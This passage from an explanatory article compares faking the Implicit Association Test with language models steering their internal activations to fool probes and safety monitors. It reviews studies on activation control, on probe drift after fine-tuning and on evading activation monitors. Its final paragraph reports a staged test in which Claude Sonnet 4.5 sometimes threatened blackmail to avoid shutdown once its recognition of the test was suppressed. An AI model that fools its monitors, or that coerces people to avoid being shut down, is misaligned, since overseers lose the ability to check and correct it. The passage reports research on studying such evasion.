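Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but the two tests may well measure different abilities. The benchmark tests whether a model can activate a concept it is given by name. In the fixed-sentence experiment, the model has to work out from a series of numbers what to change. A low benchmark score is therefore not good evidence that a model can't influence a monitor.

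Kowalski and colleagues also tested whether activation control interferes with other work. When Gemma 3 27B solved algebra problems while representing an unrelated concept in its activations, its accuracy didn't fall, even on problems it usually got wrong. People who fake an IAT often reveal it by slowing down or making mistakes, but in this experiment activation control couldn't be detected from the model's accuracy.

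### Newer results from Claude

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied newer Claude models with a method that identifies words a model is ready to use, whether or not it writes them. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. While it copied, the method detected *nine* and then *seven* in successive layers, but the model wrote neither word.

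Larger Claude models tended to be better at holding such content on instruction, whereas the open models' benchmark scores did not tend to rise with size. The two studies used different measures and models, so either trend might be specific to its setting. Suppression was again incomplete, because a concept the model was told to ignore remained more active than if the prompt had never mentioned it. Similarly, people told not to think about a white bear tend to think about one.

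These instructions can change only a small part of a model's activations. The patterns for words that the model is ready to use account for at most a tenth of the variation in those activations. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that Claude has trouble changing other patterns on request. A probe that reads those other patterns might be harder to fool, but these experiments didn't test that, or whether Claude could lower a safety monitor's score.

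### Where the comparison fails

In an IAT experiment, a large shift within minutes is much more likely to come from faking than from a real change in associations. A large shift in a probe's score after more training doesn't support the same conclusion, because training can change a model's representations directly, and IAT experiments have no close equivalent.

Ordinary training can weaken a probe even when no one is trying to fool it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained safety probes on two models, updated the models and tested the old probes again. After fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), the AUC fell by at least .05 in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. When the models were instead compressed to make them cheaper to run, it fell that much in only 1% to 3% of tests.

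New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the models usually still contained the information, and fine-tuning had mainly changed how they represented it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar drift, with probe accuracy falling to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Matching the new activations to the old ones restored the probes' accuracy. But the article also describes a kind of training after which even new probes performed worse, because the model had lost some of the information.

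Training can also leave a representation largely intact but change how the model uses it. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined information about who had written a text. Further training barely affected what probes could read while the model processed the text, but often made the information harder to read at the point where the model formed its answer. So a low probe score may mean that the model changed its activations on instruction, that training moved or removed the information, or that the probe was applied in the wrong place. Baldelli and colleagues note that fine-tuning can also teach a model to evade activation monitors.

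It is also hard to verify that a model's baseline is honest. A model that learned to evade a monitor during training may do so even when no one tells it to fake, like a job applicant who fakes both the baseline and the real test. Still, models are easier to test than people in one respect, because researchers can restart the same model without any memory of an earlier test and compare instructions without practice effects.

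A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did, but words such as *fake* and *fictional* appeared in its activations before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding activation patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. A researcher who treated its original behavior as the honest baseline would have missed this.
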